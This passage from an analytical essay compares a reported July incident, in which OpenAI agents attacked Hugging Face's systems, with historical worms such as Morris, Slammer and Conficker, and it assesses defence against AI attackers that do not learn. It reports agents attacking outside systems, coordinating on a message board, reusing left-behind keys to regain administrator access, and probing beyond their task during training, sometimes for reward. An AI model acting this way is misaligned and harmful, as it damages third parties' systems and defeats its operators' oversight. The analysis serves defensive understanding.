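Identical weights may be only part of the reason the agents made the same error. They had also read the same paper, and early arrivals told later ones that the check was strict. People with one source and a confident leader might have made it too. The cause matters to defenders because they can correct or exploit a shared message more easily than a shared tendency in the weights.

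The copies also did not all behave alike. They had different tasks and had read different things. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and most of them never used the message board. Of the 533 that had been on the main board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent quickly joined in. But one agent called another's activity malicious and refused to take part. One refusal among hundreds would not have stopped the attack, but it shows that defenders cannot assume that what works on one copy will work on every other.

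One change can sometimes affect nearly all copies. After the incident, OpenAI reran the test after giving the models the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use. The models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. These results are preliminary and come from the company that makes the models. The change also helps only when a system's defenders control what the agent reads first, because an attacker running its own copy would leave those instructions out.

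Frozen weights give defenders one lasting advantage. If they have a copy of the model, they can put it in the same situation thousands of times and look for something that reliably stops it, much as analysts ran the Morris worm on isolated machines. The copies in use cannot become immune to it through retraining in the meantime. Hugging Face could not have used this method during the attack, because it did not know which model was attacking it.

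### Operators who replace the model

A model that never changes after release may still be replaced by a new version a month later. AI developers can revise it by training it again, as Conficker's developers revised their worm. In his December essay, Patel describes companies that build practice environments for laboratories to train specific skills into their models. A criminal group could in principle train an open-weight model against the defences that had stopped the last version.

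How much this matters depends on whether the model's operators want it to attack. If they are using it as a weapon, they will try to repair its weaknesses, and the reassuring argument has to assume that they fail. If the model is acting against their wishes, they are among the defenders. OpenAI, for example, shut down the main model, restricted access to its weights and stopped training related versions, whereas Morris had no comparable way to recall his worm.

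Operators can also strengthen an unwanted behaviour unintentionally. OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind the main model, the model probed systems outside its task more and more often, and sometimes earned a reward for it. Training therefore made methods that worked more likely in the next version, which is some of what Conficker's developers had done by hand. Even if the weights were frozen in July, they already reflected what the model had learned in May and June.

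Information can pass to a replacement model without training. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service. OpenAI had not yet traced the earlier break-in, so nobody had removed the keys. Shutting down the earlier model would not have prevented this unless the defenders also found and deleted what it had stored.

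An agent with enough computing power and skill might eventually retrain a copy of itself. It would then be a different kind of attacker, and the second step of the argument would no longer apply. No agent in the July incident is known to have done this.

Defenders also learn between versions, particularly when a weaker system fails in public. One of METR's investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last. Defenders against worms usually got another warning, because the next worm was about as easy to notice as the previous one. People can't count on that with an AI model, because its developers are training it to be more capable and it may also become better at avoiding attention.

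### What famous worms leave out

The Morris worm, Slammer, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya are a poor sample of attackers that cannot learn, because people remember them for how far they spread or how much damage they did. A worm that stops spreading after infecting ten machines may never get a name. No good count of such failures exists, so nobody can say what share of worms succeed.

Some failed worms are known because they were versions of a worm that succeeded. The first version of Code Red, which had a programming error, infected few machines, as did WannaCry's early versions and one of its altered copies. These cases suggest that small errors often ruin a worm, and that a typical fixed attacker achieves less than the famous outbreaks did.

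The record can also omit successful worms because nobody detected them. Staniford and colleagues described a slow worm that would hide in normal traffic, and a good one might have been released without anyone finding it. The record of AI attacks has the same gap. OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of its kind, and it became known because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion.

The aims of the worms' creators also limit the comparison. Slammer only spread, NotPetya destroyed the machines it used, and WannaCry demanded quick payments. None of these worms tried to stay in control of anything for long, so they provide no evidence that a fixed attacker can't. Only Conficker was built to keep machines available to its creators, who may have wanted only ordinary criminal income. One case is too few to estimate how often a long campaign would fail, especially since Conficker's creators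 apparently stopped trying after five months.

The record is better evidence about brief attacks. One real example is enough to show that an attacker can do great damage without learning, and selection bias does not weaken that evidence. Slammer and NotPetya are two such examples, and both were far simpler than a language model. They can't show how often an AI agent would do similar damage, because an agent that improvises also has more ways to make mistakes.
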